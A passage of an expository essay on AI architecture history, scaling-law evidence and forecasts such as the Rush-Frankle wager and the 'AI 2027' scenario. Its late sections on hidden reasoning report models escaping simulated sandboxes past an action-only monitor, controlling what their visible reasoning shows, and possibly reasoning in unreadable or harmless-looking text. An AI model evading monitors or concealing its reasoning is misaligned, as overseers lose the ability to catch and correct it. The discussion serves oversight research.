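| Little benefit from the design | The repaired version falls behind on both kinds of test, even after equal text |

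Collier and Beel's translation experiment comes closest to this. They had already fixed the Neural Turing Machine's training problems, and they trained their networks for a fixed number of steps, so slow hardware did not directly count against the machine. The memory still brought no overall gain, so the likely reason is the task or the design itself. But the comparison was not quite even, because they took the scores for ordinary attention from earlier papers, and their memory machine read each sentence only from left to right, while the attention networks read it in both directions. This may account for some of the memory machine's lower score on Romanian.

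DeepMind's 2022 study of 15 artificial tasks provides some evidence on the other kind of test. A network with a tape solved several tasks that neither the LSTM nor the Transformer could solve, and speed did not affect the scores. The two experiments suggest that the choice of task mattered more than training problems or slow hardware, but they used different designs and neither was large.

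## Whether small tests predict which architecture wins at scale

Researchers judged differentiable computers almost entirely on small networks. The companies that train the largest models also choose designs from small trial runs, because a full-sized run costs too much to do for every idea. This works only if the design that does best in small runs also tends to do best at full size.

### Scaling curves

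The usual yardstick in language modelling is the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a Transformer's loss falls along a smooth curve as its size, data or training compute grows. The curve is a power law:

L = a·C^(−b)

Here C is compute, and researchers fit the constants a and b to their runs. On logarithmic axes the curve is a straight line with steepness b. When Kaplan and colleagues varied the number of weights instead of compute, b was about 0.076, so doubling the size cut the loss by about 5%. The network's shape hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

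If two designs have different values of a and b, their curves may cross. In an invented example, design A has a loss of 3.0·C^(−0.05) and design B has a loss of 3.6·C^(−0.07), with C measured relative to the smallest run.

| Compute | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.60 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 2.61 |
| 9,100 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 1.37 |

The curves cross where C^0.02 = 1.2, near C = 9,100. Design B loses every test that uses less compute than that. To match B's result at a million units of compute, A would need about 6.5 million.

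B's loss is 20% higher than A's at the smallest size but only 9% higher at C = 100, so someone with only the two smallest runs could see that B was catching up. They could not say when B would overtake A, because small errors in the slope make a large difference to the forecast. If B's true exponent were 0.065 instead of 0.07, the crossing would move from C = 9,100 to about 190,000.

### The LSTM and the Transformer

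Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs, which predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as Transformers did but fell behind on later tokens. A test on short passages would therefore have missed much of the Transformer's advantage.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how Transformers and LSTMs scale. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. Before fitting the curves, they subtracted 1.9 from every loss to account for the estimated randomness in text that no model can predict. The scaling exponent was 0.093 for a modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to 2017 training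 budgets gives a ratio of about 77.

The two fitted lines also cross at roughly 10^13 arithmetic operations if one extends them to smaller budgets. That is about a thousandth of the smallest budget in the fit, so the exact figure means little, but the crossing suggests that an LSTM would look better only in extremely small runs.

The final experiments took three days on eight V100 graphics chips, so a team with a modest budget could have seen that the Transformer had the steeper scaling curve if it had trained several sizes of each design and tuned them with equal care. Tuning is also the weak point of the measurement. Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, and they accept that better settings might narrow the gap. Their 128-token passages probably favoured the LSTM, but they also sent its error signal back only 32 steps at a time, which probably put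 it at a disadvantage.

### Ten architectures at several sizes

The broadest comparison is *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, in which Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained ten kinds of network, with 15 million to 40 billion weights, on the same text. The table gives the loss for five of them. An automated search designed the Evolved Transformer, the GLU-Transformer adds gates to the feedforward layers, the Switch Transformer is a mixture of experts, and the Performer uses a form of linear attention.

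| Size | Transformer | Evolved | GLU | Switch | Performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.35 | 2.01 | 2.88 |
| Small | 2.02 | 2.04 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.44 |
| Base | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.71 | 1.66 | 2.23 |
| Large | 1.61 | 1.62 | 1.56 | 1.56 | 2.16 |
| XL | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.49 | 1.62 | – |

The Evolved Transformer was slightly ahead of the standard Transformer at the smallest size and behind at every larger size, even though its two largest versions used more compute than their standard counterparts. The GLU-Transformer's lead shrank from 0.12 to nothing. The standard Transformer improved faster with compute than any other design, although it was rarely the best at a given size. Tay and colleagues advised caution about spending heavily on designs that change attention drastically.

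Some of these results were poor guides to what came later. The Switch Transformer's fitted slope was less than half the plain Transformer's, partly because its largest version did worse than the one below it. Tay and colleagues warned that they had scaled that version badly, and mixtures of experts, the family it belongs to, have since become standard in large open models. The Performer's curve was nearly flat, yet several of those models now use delta-rule layers, which are also a kind of linear attention. A measured slope is weaker evidence about a whole family of designs than about the version tested and the way it was scaled.

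Models with the same loss could also perform very differently on language tasks. In the study, the large Transformer, the largest Funnel Transformer (which shortens the sequence as it passes through the layers) and the largest MLP-Mixer (which replaces attention over the input with simpler mixing) all had a loss of 1.61. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, they scored 78.3, 68.0 and 58.9 respectively.

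### Modifications that did not carry over

A promising design can also fail when someone else builds it at the same size. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of published modifications in one codebase. They applied each to a Transformer with 223 million weights, kept the settings fixed, and tested the modified model on language modelling, three fine-tuning tasks and translation.

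Most of the modifications brought no meaningful gain. Those that helped tended to be small changes, such as a different activation function, to use more weights or more time, or to come from the same codebase the tests used. Errors in reimplementing the modifications are unlikely to explain this result. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied said it was correct.

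The Universal Transformer, which had passed all 20 bAbI tasks, had a worse final loss than the standard model (2.05 compared with 1.84), even though it used nearly four times as much computation. Narang and colleagues then tried 25 other configurations of it. Only two did better than the first, and neither matched the standard model.

Rankings also changed during training. An eighth of the way through the run, a variant called mixture of softmaxes had a higher loss than the standard model (2.227 against 2.182), but it finished with a lower one (1.821 against 1.838). Transparent attention, which adds extra connections between layers, was level with the standard model at the same point but finished behind it.

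Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They tested 19 newer modifications (their count of 20 includes the unmodified model) in models with 1.2 billion weights and scored each on its average across 12 standard tests. Only two improvements were statistically significant after a strict correction for testing so many ideas at once.

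They then trained a selection again with 3 billion weights. All seven of the promising designs that finished training still beat the standard model, and the two failures that finished still did worse than it. But the order of the seven changed a great deal. The best at the smaller size came sixth, and the seventh came first. So the small test was a good guide to whether a change helped, but not to which change helped most. Even the first finding is a little less certain than it seems, because all seven comparisons used the same single run of the standard model. If that run happened to be unusually poor, all seven designs would have looked better than they were.

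The step from 1.2 to 3 billion weights is also far too short to rule out a crossing like the one in the invented example. Zhao and colleagues left out linear attention, so their study doesn't cover the hybrids in recent open models. Much of the evidence on those hybrids still comes from their developers.

### Starting from random weights

Long Range Arena, a benchmark from 2020, was supposed to show which designs handle long inputs well. Its six tasks use sequences of about 1,000 to 16,000 symbols. In one, the network computes the value of nested operations, such as the maximum of a list that contains another list. In others, it classifies film reviews read one letter at a time, or decides whether a path connects two points in an image read as a single line of pixels.

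Transformers did poorly at first, and their scores became a common argument for new architectures such as S4, a recurrent design built to retain information over long sequences. But the standard practice was to start each network from random weights and train it only on the labelled answers. In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) first trained the network to predict hidden or upcoming symbols, using only the task's own training inputs, and then trained it on the labelled answers.

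| Network | Average from random weights | Average after pretraining on the task's data |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer at the benchmark's original size | 53.7% | 81.8% |
| Larger Transformer with newer position encodings | 74.3% | 86.2% |
| S4 | 86.1% | 86.8% |

The original gap between the Transformer and S4 was 32 points. A larger, more modern Transformer reduced it to 12, and pretraining both networks reduced it to about half a point. Pretraining takes extra computation, but Amos and colleagues found large gains even when total computation was the same with and without it. S4 kept one clear advantage, because it needed less computation and could handle a version of the path task with 65,536 symbols that was computationally impractical for the Transformer.

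Nearly all the comparisons from 2014 to 2018, including those on copying, graphs and bAbI, trained models from random weights. Some of the LSTM's worst results may therefore reflect its starting point. On the graph tasks, for example, it never got past the first lesson, and pretraining it to predict the next item in the graph descriptions might have helped.

Pretraining could have helped differentiable computers as well. A network that had already learned to store and retrieve text might have been less likely to ignore its memory, as the networks in Franke and colleagues' failed runs did. The disappointing translation results also came from networks without pretraining, so they too are weaker evidence against the architecture than they seem.

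The case for external memory is harder to dismiss for inputs longer than those in training. Amos and colleagues tested networks on the same kinds of sequences used in training, but the Neural Turing Machine's main advantage was in copying lists several times longer than any it was trained on. Pretraining on short lists would not obviously lead a network to learn a procedure that works on long ones.

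### How much of the progress came from architecture

If a design's advantage grows with compute, it can help a large laboratory a great deal while barely helping a small one. Gundlach and colleagues used their curves to estimate how much less compute a 2023 training method needed than an LSTM to reach the same loss. At the largest compute budgets of 2023, they estimated a total reduction of 3,360-fold.

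| Change | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early Transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they counted | about 2.6-fold |

Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compared them on a logarithmic scale, where the move to the Transformer accounts for 72% of the total. Later changes to the Transformer barely altered its slope, from 0.089 for an early version to 0.093 for a modern one. In small runs, the combined gain from all the changes they tested was less than tenfold.

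The 352-fold figure depends on a long extrapolation from tiny models. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% and held the curve fixed at 10^16 operations, the total ranged from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* called an earlier version of the estimate "heroically extrapolating" and suggested that better training data explains much of the progress people credit to algorithms.

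*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested that suggestion by combining published model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. With 10^19 operations of training, newer data gave a 12-fold gain on a set of simple benchmarks, and newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Every recipe used a Transformer, though, so the result is compatible with one very large architectural gain in 2017 and modest ones afterwards. Patel and Han warn that their runs may have been too small to show gains that depend on scale.

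Mixtures of experts may also save more compute as scale grows. Gundlach and colleagues credited them with a constant twofold saving, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that estimated savings of 7-fold and 20-fold, rising with compute. If those studies are right, architecture's share since 2017 could be larger than either estimate of it suggests.

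Gundlach and colleagues worry that small tests will miss designs that help only at scale, since such a design could even look harmful when small. Forethought points out that growing budgets also make these designs easier to find. By 2026, even a badly built Transformer would plainly beat an LSTM. That is reassuring about neglected designs in general, but someone still has to try them at scale, and a machine that runs slowly may never be tried at that scale.

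### Which signs to look for

The slope of performance across several model sizes is probably the most useful sign, because it distinguished the LSTM from the Transformer in runs that used very little compute. Hardly anyone measured it for differentiable computers. Price and colleagues came closest with the Neural GPU. Enlarging the model helped it handle much longer inputs at first but then stopped helping, which suggested that size alone would not make the design reliable.

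The spread in results between random seeds shows how large a gain must be to be meaningful. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, differences below about half a percentage point could be chance. A wide spread is also a bad sign in itself. In Narang and colleagues' study, early losses typically varied by less than 0.02 between runs, but two versions that reused the same weights in every layer varied by about 0.3 and finished with the worst losses of all. By this measure, the differentiable neural computer's erratic bAbI runs were already a bad sign in 2016. A narrow spread is a less reliable sign of success. HybridNorm, one of the two changes that passed Zhao and colleagues' strict test, broke down at 3 billion weights with all three seeds they tried.

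Speed on real chips is easy to measure and often decides whether a design gets used. Narang and colleagues tested product key memory, a large lookup table inside a Transformer, and it lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.798. But it also ran 14 times slower than the standard model, so few teams would have chosen it. The cause was an inefficient implementation, and a faster method can make a slow design practical, as it did for delta-rule layers. Throughput therefore better predicts whether people will soon adopt a design than whether the idea is good.

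A ranking at one size deserves much less weight, especially when the designs perform similarly. So does a best run, or a synthetic-task score from a model trained from random weights. Loss is a reasonable guide for small changes but a risky one for designs that alter attention. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, replacing the softmax with a sigmoid raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average test score by 16 points. Most of the published evidence for differentiable computers, and much of the evidence against them, was of these weaker kinds.

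## Predictions about architectures and how they fared

In *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks* (September 2016), Olah and Carter identified four promising additions to recurrent networks and noted that all four relied on attention. They predicted, without scaling curves to go on, that networks with these additions would be important. That prediction is too vague to score as it stands, but it becomes more useful if we separate the task each addition performed from the mechanism it used.

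| Addition | Its job | Did the mechanism last? | Did the job become important? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Turing Machines | Storing and revising information outside the weights | No | Since 2025, in other forms |
| Attentional interfaces | Focusing on the relevant part of an input | Yes, but without the recurrent network | Yes |
| Adaptive computation time | Spending more steps on harder inputs | No | Yes, mostly through written reasoning |
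| Neural programmers | Combining networks with exact programs | No | Yes, through code and tools |

Graves had proposed adaptive computation time earlier that year, which lets a recurrent network take several steps on a single input. After each step a "halting neuron" produces a weight, and the network stops once the sum of the weights reaches nearly one. If the first three weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the network stops at the third step and reduces the last weight to 0.2 so that the total is one. The output is then 0.3·y(1) + 0.5·y(2) + 0.2·y(3), where y(i) is the result of step i. A penalty during training discourages needless steps. Language models now spend more computation on harder problems, but they do it by writing more text.

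Olah and Carter also compared their machines to a person working with a piece of paper or a computer, who takes an action, sees the result and acts again. Language models use tools in much the same way today. But Olah and Carter expected attention to make this learnable, by trying every action a little and merging the results. They thought reinforcement learning was "attacking the hardest version of this problem" and that its solutions were hard to use. The systems that succeeded nevertheless rely on discrete tool calls.

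The predictions were right about attention and mostly right about the jobs, but wrong about the recurrent network and three of the four mechanisms. The jobs were easier to predict. Someone was likely to find a useful way to combine neural networks with ordinary programs, but the claim that this would happen inside a differentiable network was riskier, and it turned out to be wrong.

### The Rush and Frankle wager

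Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech and Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, bet on a prediction that is much easier to check. Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" still leads on most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027, and Rush wins if it doesn't.

Rush explained his side of the bet in the CS224U podcast's *Podcast episode: Sasha Rush* (2022). He was interested in S4, a recurrent design that was already performing well on various tasks. While preparing a talk on how Transformers had changed in five years, he had also concluded, rather gloomily, that nothing important about the core design had changed. Code from 2017 still looked much like current code. He took the bet because he was optimistic about science and hoped that someone in a lab with a small budget could still come up with something radically new.

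By an October 2022 interview, Rush already expected to lose his wager with Frankle. Anyone training a very large model has to plan years ahead, collect the chips and build the systems, so he thought they would avoid major changes even if a better architecture existed. He also expected chip makers to build the Transformer into their hardware, which would make alternatives harder to explore. These are strong reasons to favor Frankle's side even if the Transformer isn't the best design. Rush called the wager a bet on "the progress of science and the sociology of science" as much as on language processing.

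By early December 2026, Frankle looked very likely to win the bet. Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Quadratic Attention*, knew of no model in a leaderboard's top ten that was a hybrid or avoided attention's quadratic complexity. In June 2026, Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues wrote in *On Subquadratic Architectures* that Transformers "dominate modern sequence modeling". Their team included Sepp Hochreiter, co-inventor of the LSTM, and was promoting a modern descendant of it, so they had no reason to exaggerate the Transformer's dominance. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, a review from the same month, finds that the core architecture has changed less than scale, data and alignment training, which is close to what Rush had concluded four years earlier.

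The remaining doubt is about hybrids. Several large open models now use three delta-rule layers for every attention layer, and the developers of the strongest closed models don't disclose their architectures. If one of those closed models turned out to be a hybrid, Rush and Frankle would have to decide whether it was "Transformer-like".

### Why two forecasting sites disagreed

In May 2024, will_aldred and elifland posted nearly the same question on the forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasters put the Transformer's chance at 72% in October 2024, 90% in February 2025 and 98% in October 2025.

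Some of that rise reflects the shrinking time in which a rival could appear. If the monthly risk of the Transformer losing its lead had been constant, 72% with 27 months left would have become about 83% with 15 months left. The rest of the rise, to 98%, came from forecasters changing their minds or from a change in who was forecasting. The number of forecasters grew from 13 to 19, so a few newcomers could have moved the figure a lot.

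Play-money traders on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* were far less sure. That market, which copies the wager's wording, stood at 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The definition might explain their doubt, since traders had asked whether hybrids and mixtures of experts would count. One trader reported asking Rush, who replied in effect that a mixture of experts counts if the experts are Transformers.

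Definitions probably explain only part of the gap. "Transformer-like" is if anything broader than the "transformer models" in the Metaculus question, so the wording alone should make Manifold's figure higher. If traders agreed with Metaculus that an attention-based model had a 98% chance of leading, gave a 30% chance that this model would be a hybrid, and were certain that no hybrid would count, the price would still be 0.98 × 0.7, or about 69%. They would have to think hybrids were even more likely for the price to fall to 64%, and Rush's reported answer suggests he reads "Transformer-like" generously.

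Neglect is a likelier explanation for much of it. Between August 2025 and April 2026, the number of traders rose only from 126 to 129, and the total amount traded from about 23,000 to 25,000 units of play money. Hardly anyone traded, although anyone who believed the 98% figure could have bought at 64% and expected a profit of more than 50%.

Other Manifold markets have clearer definitions. *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* counted a model as new only if it differed from the Transformer as much as the Transformer differs from recurrent networks. It stood at 97% in December 2025, when only weeks remained and the outcome was easy to predict. *[Carlini questions] Will we still use (slight modifications of) transformer-based LLMs* counts state-space models, the family that includes S4, as new architectures. It had only four traders, who gave the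 Transformer 80% for January 2027 and 52% for January 2030.

*Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* uses the broadest definition, counting any network that does most of its mixing between tokens by attention, including linear attention. A hybrid with three delta-rule layers to one attention layer would qualify, because the delta rule is a correction to linear attention. Yet traders put the chance of a yes at just 51%, presumably because the question reaches further into the future. In April 2026 another market, *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?*, stood at 15%. It covers image recognition and other fields as well as language, so a yes requires a bigger change than a win for Rush in the wager. But it also allows a year longer, and 15% is hard to reconcile with the 36% chance that traders on the same site were giving him.

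### A debate decided by applause

The company Pathway advertised *Transformers vs. Post-Transformers* (2026), a debate in San Francisco on 5 May 2026, in the style of a boxing match. Łukasz Kaiser, who had worked on the Neural GPU before he helped design the Transformer, was to defend the Transformer. His opponents were to be Adrian Kosowski of Pathway, Mathias Lechner of Liquid AI and Llion Jones of Sakana AI. Jones also helped invent the Transformer, and Pathway emphasized that he had changed sides.

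An applause meter would pick the winner, so the result is worth very little as a forecast. Pathway also supplied its chief executive as a moderator, and all three challengers led companies exploring alternatives. Jones's move is slightly more informative, since he knows the design as well as anyone. But looking for something better than the Transformer is reasonable even if one thinks success is unlikely.

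Pathway's announcement also cited a prediction, which it attributed to *The Wall Street Journal*, that in 2026 post-Transformers "will rule AI". The public evidence supports this only if the hybrids in open models count as post-Transformers and a strong minority position counts as ruling. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* mentions a prediction by Sam Altman of OpenAI that another architecture as important as the Transformer remains to be found. His prediction is safer because it has no deadline and so can never be shown to be wrong.

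### The forecast of hidden reasoning

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, makes a more specific forecast about architecture. In the scenario, a fictional company gives its model "neuralese recurrence and memory" in March 2027, so that the model can think for a long time without writing its thoughts down as text.

In an ordinary Transformer, information can get from a late layer back to an early one only through a written token. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. Inside the network, each position has a vector of several thousand numbers. A vector of 4,000 16-bit numbers has 64,000 bits, nearly 3,900 times as many. The scenario's model sends such vectors directly back to its early layers. Its long-term memory is also a set of vectors, some shared by every copy that a company or profession uses.

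These figures are upper limits, and a network might use only a small part of the extra capacity. But researchers at Meta had already built a version of the idea in 2024.

*AI 2027* guesses that the leading companies hadn't adopted this approach by 2025 because the gain was too small to justify losing the Transformer's parallel training. With hidden vectors, the Transformer would have to finish its pass for one word before starting on the next, a limitation familiar to anyone who had trained a Neural Turing Machine. The scenario forecasts that the tradeoff will look much better by April 2027, because techniques will have improved and more of the training will take place after the model has learned from existing text.

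The shift toward trial and error in training helps hidden recurrence less than it may seem. Suppose a company spends 90% of its training time on existing text and 10% on trial and error. If working token by token makes the first part 20 times slower, total training time rises 18-fold. With an even split, it still rises more than tenfold. It would make sense to add hidden recurrence only during trial and error, when the model has to produce its attempts one token at a time anyway. Even then, the model would learn from a finished attempt more slowly than a Transformer, which can process the whole attempt in parallel. It would also have to learn to use its new channel late in training.

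*AI 2027* says models might instead learn to reason in an artificial language that people can't easily read, or in English that training has made to look harmless. It also says the first AI systems to automate AI research may still reason in mostly honest English, which would make misaligned goals much easier to notice.

In early December 2026, four months before the deadline, there was no public sign that any leading model worked this way. The writable states in open hybrids don't count, because each stays inside its own layer and carries nothing from late layers to early ones. The lack of public signs is weak evidence, since developers may keep such designs secret. But the people overseeing frontier models were still studying what the models write when they reason, which would be odd if the models had stopped writing out their reasoning.

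### What overseers lose without written reasoning

Reading a model's written reasoning is one of the main ways to catch it cheating or planning something its developers don't want. The Transformer's fixed number of layers helps somewhat, because a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text. Hidden recurrence would remove that constraint, so a model could work through a long plan in vectors, and people would have to rely on the model's own summary or on still-limited interpretability tools.

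But models don't need a new architecture to reason without writing out their steps. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems with no visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. When testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, the models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute doesn't think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

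An OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues (November 2026), *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. This makes sense because a better-trained network can recall a result that a weaker one has to work out, and can fit more useful steps into its layers. The fixed number of layers limits how many steps can depend on one another in a single pass, but a harmful plan may not need more steps than that.

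Modest design changes could add to the effect. DeepSeek's phrase tables seem to free early layers for other work, and delta-rule layers can track some changes that a fixed number of ordinary attention layers probably can't. Neither is hidden recurrence in the sense of *AI 2027*, and developers wouldn't have to announce either as such.

The name of an architecture is a poor warning sign for oversight. It would be better to measure the ability itself, for example by giving each new model problems that need more and more steps, letting it write only the answer, and recording where it starts to fail. That test works on Transformers, hybrids and designs not known outside the company.

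### Working through one forecast

Suppose someone wants to forecast whether hidden recurrence will spread. The forecast should be about a function, such as passing vectors from late layers back to early ones between tokens, because designers may call it "neuralese" or something else entirely. It also needs a criterion that a stranger could check:

*By 31 December 2028, at least one of the ten highest-ranked open-weight models on a leaderboard chosen in advance will do this in normal use, according to its published code or technical report.*

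Vectors that only make generation faster don't count, and neither does a state that stays within one layer.

A reasonable starting estimate of the chance that leading systems will adopt a new family of architectures is 15%. The twelve designs used earlier to test the explanations of the decline fall into about eight families if repaired versions are grouped with their originals. Leading systems adopted two of the eight, the Transformer and delta-rule layers, which is 25%. But the Transformer is on the list because it succeeded, and without it the rate is one in seven, or 14%. Zhao and colleagues found a similar rate when they tested modifications to the Transformer, with two of 19, or 11%, passing their strict test.

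The next step is to convert this probability to odds and multiply the odds by a factor for each feature of the design. A 15% probability is odds of 15 to 85, or 0.18.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 15% | 25% |
| Base rate as odds | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Parallel training | × 1/3 | × 1/2 | × 4/5 |
| Stability between seeds | × 0.6 | × 0.8 | × 1 |
| Gain per unit of compute | × 1 | × 2 | × 3 |
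| Final odds | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Final chance | 2% | 12% | 44% |

These factors are judgements, not measurements. The need for parallel training counts against the design, since no architecture family that had to train one step at a time got into leading systems. The middle factor is a half rather than lower because developers could leave hidden recurrence out of pretraining. Stability is a smaller worry because, although hidden recurrence would bring back the training problems of the old recurrent networks, methods for keeping signals in a safe range have improved.

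The main reason for optimism is the gain per unit of compute. Long written reasoning is slow and fills the model's memory, so a company with many users would save a great deal if a few hidden steps could replace hundreds of tokens. It is uncertain whether they can do so at full scale, and *AI 2027* itself supposes that the gains were small with 2025 methods.

The judgements are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so a sensible range is narrower than the table's extremes, perhaps 5% to 30%. New evidence could change the estimate substantially. Suppose an independent team trained the design at several sizes with several seeds, and it beat an ordinary Transformer by a growing margin after equal time on the same chips. If that result were ten times as likely for a design that later spreads as for one that doesn't, the estimate would rise from 12% to nearly 60%.

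### Reasons to distrust the estimate

Eight families is a small sample. If one more had been adopted, the rate without the Transformer would be two in seven (29%) instead of one in seven (14%). The rate also depends on how designs are grouped into families and whether the count includes designs that never became well known, most of which failed.

The procedure's factors come from hindsight about the differentiable neural computer and delta-rule layers, so applying it to those cases doesn't test it, even though both results look good. For the differentiable neural computer in 2016, the low factors and the middle base rate give about 3%. For delta-rule layers in late 2024, the procedure gives 41%, with a factor of two for their new parallel training method and another two for the memory they save. Still, people could have asked some of the right questions at the time. In 2015, a year before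 the differentiable neural computer appeared, Kaiser and Sutskever complained that the Neural Turing Machine had to take too many small steps in sequence.

Because companies keep their architectures secret, the forecast has to be judged on open models, but hidden recurrence may appear first in closed ones. A company might use it for years without saying so, and a forecast that was correct about open models could then be useless to overseers. A question about closed models would cover the right systems, but it might never be possible to answer it reliably.

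The base rate also comes from a time when people designed nearly all the architectures. Fichtl and colleagues describe STAR, which uses an evolutionary search to design architectures for several goals at once, such as low perplexity, low memory use and fast response on a particular device. Its designs beat carefully tuned Transformers and hybrids on various measures, and Liquid AI used a slightly modified one in LFM2, a model for small devices. PostNAS reduces the compute needed for the search by starting from an already trained Transformer and looking for better attention blocks. AI systems now also do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, and they can propose designs, write the code and run the trials much faster than people did.

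This should raise the chance that something displaces today's designs, though it gives little indication of which design will do it. Running more small trials also produces more false successes. If a system tries 1,000 useless changes and one in 20 looks helpful by chance, it ends up with 50 false successes. The Evolved Transformer, which automated search produced, lost its small lead in this way when Tay and colleagues scaled it up. Somebody still has to pay for larger runs to separate the real improvements from the lucky ones, and Rush expected to lose his bet because of the cost of those runs.
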